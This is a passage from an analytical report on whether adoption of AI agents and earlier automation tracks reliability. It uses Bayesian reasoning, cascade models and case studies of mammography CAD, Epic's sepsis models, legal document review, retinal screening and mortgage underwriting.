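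Weak evidence from many firms can add up, but the firms that hold back count as well as the adopters. Suppose 20 firms out of 100 deploy the agent, each deciding independently with the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15. A forecaster who counts only the adopters multiplies twenty likelihood ratios of 2 and becomes almost certain that the agent is reliable. But the 80 firms that held back each contribute a ratio of 0.82, and together they outweigh the adopters. Belief that the agent is reliable falls to 16%, because 20 adopters is closer to the 15 expected if it is unreliable than to the 30 expected if it is reliable. If the law stopped nine firms in ten from adopting, just three adopters out of 100 would raise that belief to 64%. A count of adopters therefore means little without an estimate of how many firms were free to adopt.

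Continued review is also only weak evidence that an agent is unreliable, because review may be cheap. In Ahuja's tests, a person had to check all the output of tools that stated no confidence, but only 49% of the output of tools that cited their sources and stated their confidence. Most of the tools in the second group kept remaining errors within 1%. If this cut the bank's average review cost from $5 to $2.45 without letting more errors through, the bank would keep reviewing until the error rate fell to 0.027%, half the earlier limit.

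Firms also have reason to keep some review because one unreviewed error can lead to others. If an agent enters the wrong account number in a supplier's record, every later payment that relies on the record will go to the wrong account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Reviewing only some actions can then be best, whereas without that effect a firm should review either everything or nothing. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review should work alone on 78% of actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers don't come from real firms, but it gives a sensible reason to keep checking some of a good agent's work.

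### Copying

When many firms adopt the same agent, some may be following others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard account of this. In its basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal about whether it is worthwhile and can see earlier people's decisions but not their signals.

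An information cascade can form when hospitals decide in turn whether to adopt an agent and each can see the earlier decisions. In a simple example, each hospital runs a pilot that gives the right verdict on the agent 75% of the time. The first hospital follows its pilot's result. The second can infer that result from the first one's decision, so it makes the same decision if its own pilot agrees and tosses a coin if the two conflict. If both adopt and the third hospital's pilot goes badly, the third still adopts, because it knows that the first pilot went well and that the second probably did too, and together these outweigh its own result. The third hospital therefore adopts whatever its pilot finds, and so does every later hospital, since each is in the same position.

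Later adoptions add little or no evidence. The first has a likelihood ratio of 3, because a good pilot is three times as probable if the agent is reliable than if it is not. The second has a ratio of only 1.4, because the adopter might have decided by coin toss. The third and all later adoptions have a ratio of exactly 1. A forecaster who starts at even odds should be 81% sure that the agent is reliable after two adoptions, and no more sure after two thousand. If 20 hospitals had each relied on their own pilot alone and all had adopted, the odds would be about 3.5 billion to one in favor of reliability.

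The same 81% is the chance that a cascade, once it forms, goes the right way. For pilots with accuracy *p* it is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

Nearly one cascade in five thus ends with everybody making the wrong choice, even though the hospitals together have more than enough pilot results to get it right. The outcome can be worse if the first hospital is known to have slightly better judgment, because the second then defers to it immediately and the whole sector's adoption reflects a single pilot. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from simply following their seniors.

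Cascades break easily when new information becomes public because they rest on so little evidence. With signals that are 75% accurate, an average of one public signal per thousand decisions raises the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. The 1992 paper also describes a New Mexico village where growers took up a hybrid corn with three times the yield. By 1947, 60% had adopted it, but two years later only 3% still grew it because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Published audits and incident reports could similarly correct a mistaken run of adoptions.

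Real organisations probably copy less than the model implies. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a meta-study of experiments in which people followed their own information more often than was good for them. This made their decisions worse but helped observers learn from them, because later choices still reflected some private evidence. Hospitals can also do more than accept or reject an agent. As the 2021 review explains, cascades don't form when people can adjust their actions finely enough to reflect what they privately know. A hospital with a disappointing pilot might still buy the agent because its neighbours did, but have a nurse check every output. An outsider who records how much each hospital reviews can detect doubts that wouldn't show up in a list of customers.

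### Shared suppliers and the effective number of adopters

Even firms that never look at each other can make the same mistake if they rely on the same vendor's test results or the same consultant. Statisticians handle this kind of overlap with an effective sample size. Take *n* observations with equal variance σ², where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent observations would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

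*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty adopters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about two, independent adopters. Adding more barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. If each independent adopter has a likelihood ratio of 2, a forecaster who starts at even odds should move to roughly 4 to 1, or 80%, whereas 20 independent adopters would give odds of about a million to one. This is only a rough shortcut, because the formula describes the variance of an average and assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. It still shows why the 18 NHS trusts in one regional rollout should count as little more than one independent adopter.

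Models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers may not avoid the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 test items. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an extreme correlation of 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in stock trading calls.

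These experiments measured models' answers to short questions, so the exact correlations don't apply to hospitals or banks. Still, the results make it risky to count one bank's use of Claude and another's use of GPT as two independent confirmations that agents can process payments.

The right correlation also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. If 20 hospitals each test the same agent thoroughly on their own patients, they provide nearly 20 independent tests of that agent, but much less evidence about agents in general. If all 20 relied on the vendor's validation study instead, their decisions reflect only one test of the agent.

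### How many cases without a failure are enough?

A firm that wants to stop checking an agent will usually point to a long run without errors. The rule of three, which the previous section used without proof, shows how long the run has to be. If the true failure rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is just 5%:

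(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good even for short runs. After 20 cases it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend keyhole surgery as the method of choice based on a single series.

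The bank that bears its own losses would need 200 error-free payments to support assisted use at the 1.5% limit, 1,500 to support use without review at the 0.2% limit, and 5,400 to support ending a good review. One error would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the last figure would become roughly 8,500. An outsider can use such figures to judge whether a firm could have known what its decision implies. A large bank might process 5,400 payments in a morning, while a law firm that files 300 briefs a year would need 18 years to file that many.

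The rule assumes that every failure would be noticed. If reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of the errors, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*), so it doubles to 6/*n* when they catch half. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and for how long. The length of follow-up is a problem for some uses of agents, because a missed melanoma or a badly drafted contract clause may not cause trouble for years.

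It also assumes that cases are independent, which they aren't if the agent's mistakes cluster on one type of form. With a correlation of even 0.01 between cases, 5,400 payments have an effective sample size of about 98, which raises the bound from 0.056% to around 3%.

On the other hand, the rule can be too strict, because it ignores everything the firm knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%. But the old contrast agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and nobody expected the new one to be much worse. Including that expectation lowered the bound to 0.11%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators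 nevertheless require the rule for side effects that didn't appear in trials, although it can make some of them look more common than they are.

A bank that has used earlier versions of an agent on the same payments could reasonably use Winkler and colleagues' argument to deploy the new version after fewer than 5,400 cases. If no agent has done the task before, there is nothing to compare the new one with, so the stricter rule seems right.

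### When a deployment is informative

A decision to deploy is better evidence of reliability when the firm stands to lose from the agent's mistakes. An AI exclusion, which removes insurance cover for losses arising from AI, makes a deployment more informative in this respect because the firm bears more of the loss. But a firm's legal liability can exceed what it can pay. A clinic with $1 million in assets that faces a $10 million claim bears at most a tenth of the loss. The manager who approved the agent may also have changed jobs before the claim arrives. Deployments by large, well-capitalised firms are probably better evidence than those by smaller firms.

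A decision to stop reviewing an agent's work is stronger evidence of reliability than a decision to buy the agent, provided the review was catching errors. Yu and colleagues distinguish an organisation's choice to buy a tool from its employees' choice to use it, and a hospital can buy a tool that its staff don't use. But firms seldom publish how many errors their reviewers caught, and without that figure an outsider can't tell whether a review was useful or a formality. A firm may also replace one kind of review with another. A bank that stops approving each payment may start auditing a sample afterwards, and a press release might mention only the first change.

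The firm also needs enough cases of its own and a way to notice errors in them. Strictly speaking, its record of those cases no longer applies once the vendor replaces the model. If the new version is usually better, the record is still a reasonable guide to average performance, but it can't rule out a new kind of failure.

Independent decisions to deploy an agent are stronger evidence of reliability than copied ones, though some copying is well informed. The cascade model assumes that followers see only what others did, but a hospital that studies its neighbour's error logs before adopting the same agent has the neighbour's evidence as well as its own. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see each other's signals, they eventually settle on the right choice. A late adopter that has read the logs may therefore know more than the pioneer did, even if its decision looks like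 imitation from outside.

A decision to deploy is stronger evidence of reliability if nothing else was pushing the firm to deploy. Almost all deployments involve some other pressure, since firms buy agents to save money, so a forecaster who excluded those cases would have almost none left. It is more practical to compare firms under similar pressure. If two hospitals are equally short of pharmacists and only the one with the lower recorded error rate lets its agent work alone, the shortage can't explain the difference.

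Finally, a deployment that has lasted is better evidence than one that has just begun, because the firm has had time to see the agent fail. This evidence is weaker when the decision is hard to reverse. The New Mexico growers could go back to their old corn within a season or two, but a bank that has dismissed its payments staff can't go back so easily, and may put up with an error rate it would never have accepted at the start.

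## Did earlier adoption of automation track its reliability?

The previous section used invented probabilities for how often firms adopt good and bad technology. Earlier automation in medicine, law and mortgage lending may offer real ones, because researchers have since measured how well several of the tools worked. None of these tools is an AI agent, but hospitals, law firms and lenders faced a similar choice about how far to trust them.

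Adoption was a true signal if a tool became common and later measurement found that it did better than the practice it replaced. It was a false alarm if the tool became common but was no better. Low adoption was a miss if the tool worked.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The radiologist examines the marks and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests, so this is assisted use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Early evidence for it came from laboratory studies, in which researchers ran the software on selected mammograms and counted the cancers it marked.

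Radiologists were slow to adopt computer-aided detection (CAD) at first, using it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, increased what it paid for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

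No large study of CAD in ordinary clinics appeared until 2007, when most of this growth was over. That year Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues reported on 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities had introduced CAD during those years, so the team could compare those facilities' performance before and after. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises the results.

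After the change, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. They found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 mammograms, 4.15 before and 4.20 after. The team estimated that for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, radiologists called back 156 healthy women and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. Radiologists detected 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, but only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD, too few to distinguish such a gain from chance.

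The laboratory studies may have accurately counted the cancers that CAD marked, but they did not measure whether radiologists would act on those marks in real screening. Radiologists find only four or five cancers per 1,000 women screened. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would help them find one more, but would also put 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless tissue. A radiologist who followed up every mark would call back nearly everyone, so she has to dismiss almost all the marks and can easily dismiss the useful one too.

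Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared 91.6% and 91.4% of the other women. Both differences could be due to chance. Fenton's team may have studied CAD too early, when most mammograms were on film and radiologists were still learning to use the software. Lehman's team used digital mammograms, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the results.

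The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup result, and radiologists may also have used CAD for harder cases. But the result fits earlier reports that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software hasn't marked it. If that happened here, CAD reduced the share of errors that radiologists caught, which is the danger of automation bias described earlier.

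CAD did better in a British trial of 31,057 women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it. The single reader with CAD detected about 87% of cancers and the two readers about 88%, and the single reader called back slightly more women. CAD might therefore be an acceptable substitute for a second reader, even if it doesn't improve the work of a single reader. American clinics generally have one reader and added CAD, although the evidence for that use is weaker. Britain's screening programme kept its two readers despite the better evidence for replacing one with CAD.

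American clinics didn't respond much to the bad results either. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) reports three national surveys conducted to test whether CAD use would fall after the critical studies. Among facilities with digital equipment, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

Insurance payments are the obvious explanation for CAD's adoption. By 2015, Medicare was paying roughly $7 per mammogram for CAD and many private insurers were paying over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year. A clinic that read 10,000 mammograms a year could collect $70,000 to $200,000 for using software that found no extra cancers. In the threshold model from the previous section, this payment raises the value of each use regardless of the error rate, so adopting even a useless tool can be worthwhile for the clinic.

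### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by a severe reaction to infection. It is easier to treat if doctors notice it early, and US authorities judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. In 2018 Epic released its sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model uses hospital records to calculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high.

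Epic's information sheet listed an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The first prominent outside test came in 2021, when the model was already in wide use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Per 1,000 stays, 66 patients developed sepsis. The model raised alerts for 181 patients, 22 of whom had sepsis, and missed the other 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors usually suspect sepsis without help, so the model flagged only about five patients per 1,000 stays whom doctors treated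 too late. Staff would have to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one of them.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came mostly from different definitions of success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by relying on signs that doctors are already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the health authorities' and excluded scores from after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

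The Michigan result may not have been typical. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The model therefore often worked worst at the hospitals that needed it most. Some adopters probably had a useful tool, but few could have known, because hospitals commonly introduce such models without testing them on their own patients.

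Hospitals had other reasons to adopt the model. Its supplier, Epic, didn't charge for it, and more than half of US hospitals already used Epic's records system. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* reports that the news outlet STAT found Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other upgrades. Epic replied that its programme was voluntary and required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's own. It also said sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after those systems introduced the model.

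Such falls are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because a hospital that installs a sepsis alert usually also trains its staff to look for sepsis. They could mean that a poor predictor is still worth having if it makes people pay attention. But that benefit would come from the campaign around the model, and an outsider who inferred from hundreds of adoptions that the model reliably predicted sepsis would have been wrong.

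### Technology-assisted review in litigation

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, which can mean searching millions of emails. Traditionally, teams of lawyers read them all. In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, a lawyer labels a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. Lawyers then read only the documents near the top, so nobody checks the software's decision to leave out the others, which make up most of the collection.

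*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared software with human reviewers on recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. The data came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-sponsored project that gives research teams and companies the same search problems. Two teams that used technology-assisted review averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the human reviewers averaged 59% and 32%.

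Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. At these rates, people reading everything would find about 5,900 of the relevant documents and include about 12,800 irrelevant ones. The software-assisted teams would find about 7,700 and include about 1,400 irrelevant ones. On average, these teams read 1.9% of the collection, which would be 19,000 documents here.

For this comparison, Grossman and Cormack chose two teams that had done especially well, one of them Cormack's own. Their result shows that experts could beat manual review with this method, which is consistent with the "can" in the paper's title, but a law firm would want to know how the method performs for ordinary users. Later rounds helped somewhat. The TREC report for 2011, quoted on the blog of CloudNine, a seller of document review software, concluded that several participants between 2008 and 2011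 had achieved recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure, at far lower cost than manual review, though these were still only several participants in a research exercise.

Courts accepted the method quickly. In February 2012, Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. His opinion, excerpted in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, cites their article and sets the standard that a review method should achieve higher recall and precision than the alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. The software therefore only has to do better than lawyers, who miss around four in ten relevant documents.

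Law firms moved much more slowly. Later in the decade, only a minority of lawyers in the American Bar Association's surveys used predictive coding. The surveys understate its importance, since most lawyers never handle a case with a million documents, but its use was far from universal in large cases too. In 2016 Peck declined to make New York City use predictive coding in an employment case. He thought it was the better way to search, but held that the party producing the documents could choose its own method.

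Firms could have held back for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Before 2012, a firm that used the software risked having a judge reject its search, and afterwards it could still face a long argument with the other side about how to train and test the program. Firms that bill by the hour also lose revenue if they read 2% of the documents instead of all of them. But a careful firm might also have had legitimate doubts about whether its own staff could match the TREC teams and about when to stop searching. The software ranks documents but doesn't show how many relevant ones remain, so someone has to estimate this from samples.

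On balance this was a miss, because the alternative achieved only 59% recall and 32% precision, and even a user who fell well short of the experts would probably have done better.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage early, so medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination, but many patients don't get one. IDx-DR, which its manufacturer now calls LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office and gives a diagnosis without an eye specialist. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised.

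*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the prospective trial that the FDA relied on, which had 900 participants in primary care clinics. Trained clinic staff took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin made its own diagnosis from more detailed images. The system detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy, against a target of 85% set in advance, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, against a target of 82.5%. Only 198 patients had more than mild retinopathy, so the detection rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%.

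In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease. At that rate, out of 1,000 patients, the system would correctly refer about 208, miss 30 and needlessly refer 71. About 4% of the 721 patients it cleared would have the disease. That would be alarming if patients took the test only once, but those with a normal result should come back after 12 months. If the system's mistakes were independent from year to year, it would miss a patient with the disease twice in a row only 1.6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an eye that is hard to assess one year may well be hard to assess the next.

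This was better evidence than either CAD or the sepsis model had when they spread, since it came from a prospective trial in the setting where doctors would use the system. Yet uptake was slow. In 2026, eight years after the authorisation, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeated the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics. If each clinic examined ten patients every working day, together they would reach about 2.5 million people a year, or 8% of the more than 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes. Actual use seems to have been far lower. One database of about 11 billion US insurance claims, from January 2018 to June 2023, contained fewer than 20,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Claims miss any screening that a clinic doesn't bill separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a small number.

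Late reimbursement caused part of the delay. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* dates national reimbursement to 2021, three years after the FDA's decision. Higher payment for CAD had taken four years to arrive, yet CAD then spread to most mammograms within six years, so payment can't be the whole explanation. A radiologist who adopts CAD already has the image on the screen, while a family doctor who adopts retinal screening needs a special camera, someone to operate it and time in a short appointment, all for a task that used to be left entirely to an eye clinic.

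The manufacturer also accepts liability for the system's diagnoses by contract, so a clinic's decision to adopt the system is weaker evidence of reliability. But the manufacturer has seen more of the system's results than anyone else, so an outsider could learn more about reliability from its willingness to pay for mistakes than from a list of the clinics that signed the contract.

Researchers have studied the system's effect on workloads more than its diagnostic errors after deployment. The cluster-randomised trial found that it made a specialist clinic more productive, but that result doesn't show how many patients the system wrongly cleared. Calling this case a miss therefore depends mainly on the 2018 trial.

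### Automated mortgage underwriting

Until the mid-1990s, a human underwriter read each US mortgage application and judged whether the borrower would repay. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced software to do much of this work. It compared an applicant's credit history, income, savings and down payment with the records of past loans. If the software accepted an application, the lender could go ahead with far less human checking; otherwise, an underwriter reviewed it.

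Freddie Mac's researchers found that the software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters did and also approved more applicants. The company had an interest in this result, but it had a stronger interest in being right, because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae guaranteed the loans they bought and paid when a borrower defaulted and the house didn't cover the debt. They could also check the software against the known outcomes of a huge number of loans. By the early 2000s, lenders were using it for most of the loans they sold to the two companies. Lower costs and faster decisions surely helped, but the software also worked, and the companies that chose it could check its accuracy and bore the losses when loans failed.

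Meanwhile, more lenders were selling loans to private investors through securitisation, in which a bank pools many mortgages and sells shares in the payments. Investors used statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would default. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied how such models performed on securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2006, which went to borrowers with weak credit.

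Lenders can use both hard information, such as a credit score, and soft information, which a loan officer picks up by talking to the borrower. An officer might learn that an applicant's job is about to end. A lender that will sell the loan within weeks has much less reason to ask about this than one that will keep it, since investors see only the hard information and pay the same price whatever the officer learns.

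Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper and ten of them would default. An officer whose bank keeps its loans identifies six of the ten in conversation and turns them down. Of the 94 remaining borrowers, four default, or 4.3%. A model fitted to these loans will predict a 4.3% default rate for such applicants. Once the bank starts selling its loans, the officer stops asking questions and approves all 100. Now 10% default, although the model's inputs are the same.

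Rajan and colleagues found this pattern. As securitisation grew, the interest rates on new loans depended more and more on hard information. A model fitted to loans from the early years, when lenders securitised fewer of them, underpredicted defaults in the later years. It did worst for borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information matters most. In the published version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues present this as an example of the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship may break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy. Here, lenders responded to the models themselves by learning to make loans that scored well.

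The study by Rajan and colleagues doesn't directly measure how Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software performed, because the researchers built their own default model for subprime loans, whereas the two companies had designed their software mainly for ordinary ones. Changed incentives also can't explain every such failure. Default models have broken down in a period with almost no private securitisation, and models fitted while house prices were rising were bound to predict poorly when prices fell. According to University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan himself described the incentives as "a fundamental cause", which allows for other causes.

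Adoption gave no warning. Lenders and investors relied on statistical models at least as heavily in 2006 as in 1999, because their trust was based on the models' record from the earlier period. Meanwhile, the share of losses that lenders bore had fallen, and anyone tracking that share instead of the number of users would have had a reason to worry.

### A counterexample

Adoption did not consistently rise with reliability in any of the five histories. Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, comes closest to an exception. Epic used a different statistical method and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Again, this adoption came before any independent test across several health systems.

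This time the independent results agreed with the developer's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The researchers also ran the old model in the background, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model did better at every site, so hospitals that switched had chosen the more reliable one.

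The success is modest. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. The model also can't score patients properly in their first hour unless they have had a blood count, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works at a hospital that skips this step. The hospitals that switched may also have been following Epic's upgrades rather than the evidence. If so, adoption tracked reliability only because Epic had improved its product.

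More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. About the same number of organisations used each version, despite a large difference in accuracy.

### What the cases can support

The table treats the two sepsis models separately, since hospitals made a separate decision about each.

| Tool | Good evidence of reliability | Common use | What drove or delayed adoption | Later measurement | Class |
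|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD in mammography | None for one reader in ordinary clinics | By 2008 | Extra payment for each use | No gain in accuracy, more false alarms in early use | False alarm |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Only the developer's figures | By 2021 | Free with existing software, incentive payments | Missed 67% of sepsis cases at Michigan | False alarm |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | Developer's figures, then an independent test in 2026 | 731 hospitals by August 2025 | Upgrade from the same supplier | Matched the developer's figures, but many false alerts | True signal |
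| Technology-assisted document review | 2011 | Still a minority practice in the 2010s | Disputes over method, hourly billing | High recall for several expert teams | Miss |
| Diabetic retinopathy screening | 2018 | Still rare in 2023 | Late payment, new equipment and work for clinics | Higher clinic productivity, little on missed cases | Miss |
| Automated mortgage underwriting | Mid-1990s | Early 2000s | Lower cost, buyers who bore the losses | Default models failed after lending changed | True signal, then false alarm |

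A forecaster might try to calculate a likelihood ratio from this table. Four of the tools were reliable when organisations were deciding whether to adopt them: the second sepsis model, document review, retinal screening and mortgage underwriting in the 1990s. Two of these four became common. Both unreliable tools, CAD and the first sepsis model, became common. The probability of wide adoption would then be 50% for a reliable tool and 100% for an unreliable one. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would make wide adoption evidence against reliability.

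The table leads to that absurd conclusion because it contains no unreliable tools that organisations turned down. There must have been many, perhaps far more than the tools in the other categories combined, but researchers have little reason to spend years measuring the accuracy of software that nobody bought. If eight such tools belonged in the table beside CAD and the first sepsis model, the probability of adoption for an unreliable tool would fall from 100% to 20%, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. A forecaster can't tell from these histories which ratio is closer to the truth.

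The list probably also underrepresents widely used tools that worked as expected, because they attract less attention than tools that fail. We could learn little even from a random sample of five cases. If adoption had been a lasting true signal in one of the five, the 95% confidence interval for how often this happens overall would run from about 0.5% to 72%.

Single cases can still refute a general claim, and two count against treating the number of users as a direct measure of reliability. CAD shows that nine in ten clinics can adopt a tool that isn't any good and keep it for years after large studies have produced evidence against it. Document review shows that adoption can stay low even after both researchers and judges have accepted a technology.

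The cases also fit the threshold model fairly well, though it is easy to find a fitting explanation in hindsight. The organisations that adopted CAD and the first sepsis model were paid to do so or paid nothing, and they could blame a missed cancer or a late diagnosis on many things besides the software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the losses and had the data, and they chose well at the time. The models failed after lenders began to pass on the losses.

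Adoption of CAD and the first sepsis model was a false alarm from the start, but both tools only advised a doctor, and adoption for assisted use is weak evidence in any case. The claim about AI agents concerns work that nobody reviews before it takes effect. Three of the tools did some work of this kind: document review left most documents unread by people, retinal screening gave a diagnosis without a specialist, and mortgage software approved loans with little human checking. All three had good evidence behind them before they spread, but trust in the mortgage models still became a false alarm once lending changed. Organisations were slow to adopt document review and retinal screening. This is compatible with the idea that they are more careful when they remove the human check, though law and habit would produce the same delay.

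Three cases are too few to show whether adoption tracked reliability. A better test would start with every automated tool that a regulator cleared in a given year, including those that failed to sell, and measure each one's accuracy and adoption over the following decade. The FDA's records of authorised devices would make this possible in medicine, but someone would have to pay for accuracy studies of products that have already left the market.

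## How is adoption measured, and how far can the records be trusted?

Researchers judged the earlier tools from insurance claims, national surveys and follow-up studies, many of which appeared years after organisations had decided whether to adopt them. For AI agents, a forecaster has to rely on newer surveys and what governments and firms publish about the systems they use. Most of these sources count organisations or products and rarely show how much work agents do without review, which would be a better guide to reliability.

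### What an adoption figure leaves open

To judge what an adoption figure implies about reliability, readers need to know who answered the survey, what the percentage is a share of, what counted as an agent and whether trials were included. They also need to know how much harm a mistake could do and how much of the work people still review.

Suppose a survey gets answers from 100 of a country's 500 insurers, and 60 of the 100 use an agent for something. The headline could be "60% use agents". Those agents carry out a million tasks a month. Employees approve 980,000 of the results, and the other 20,000, mostly reminders to send in a missing document, take effect without review. Another headline could be "2% of uses are autonomous". Both are correct, because the first is a share of the firms that answered and the second is a share of their agents' tasks.

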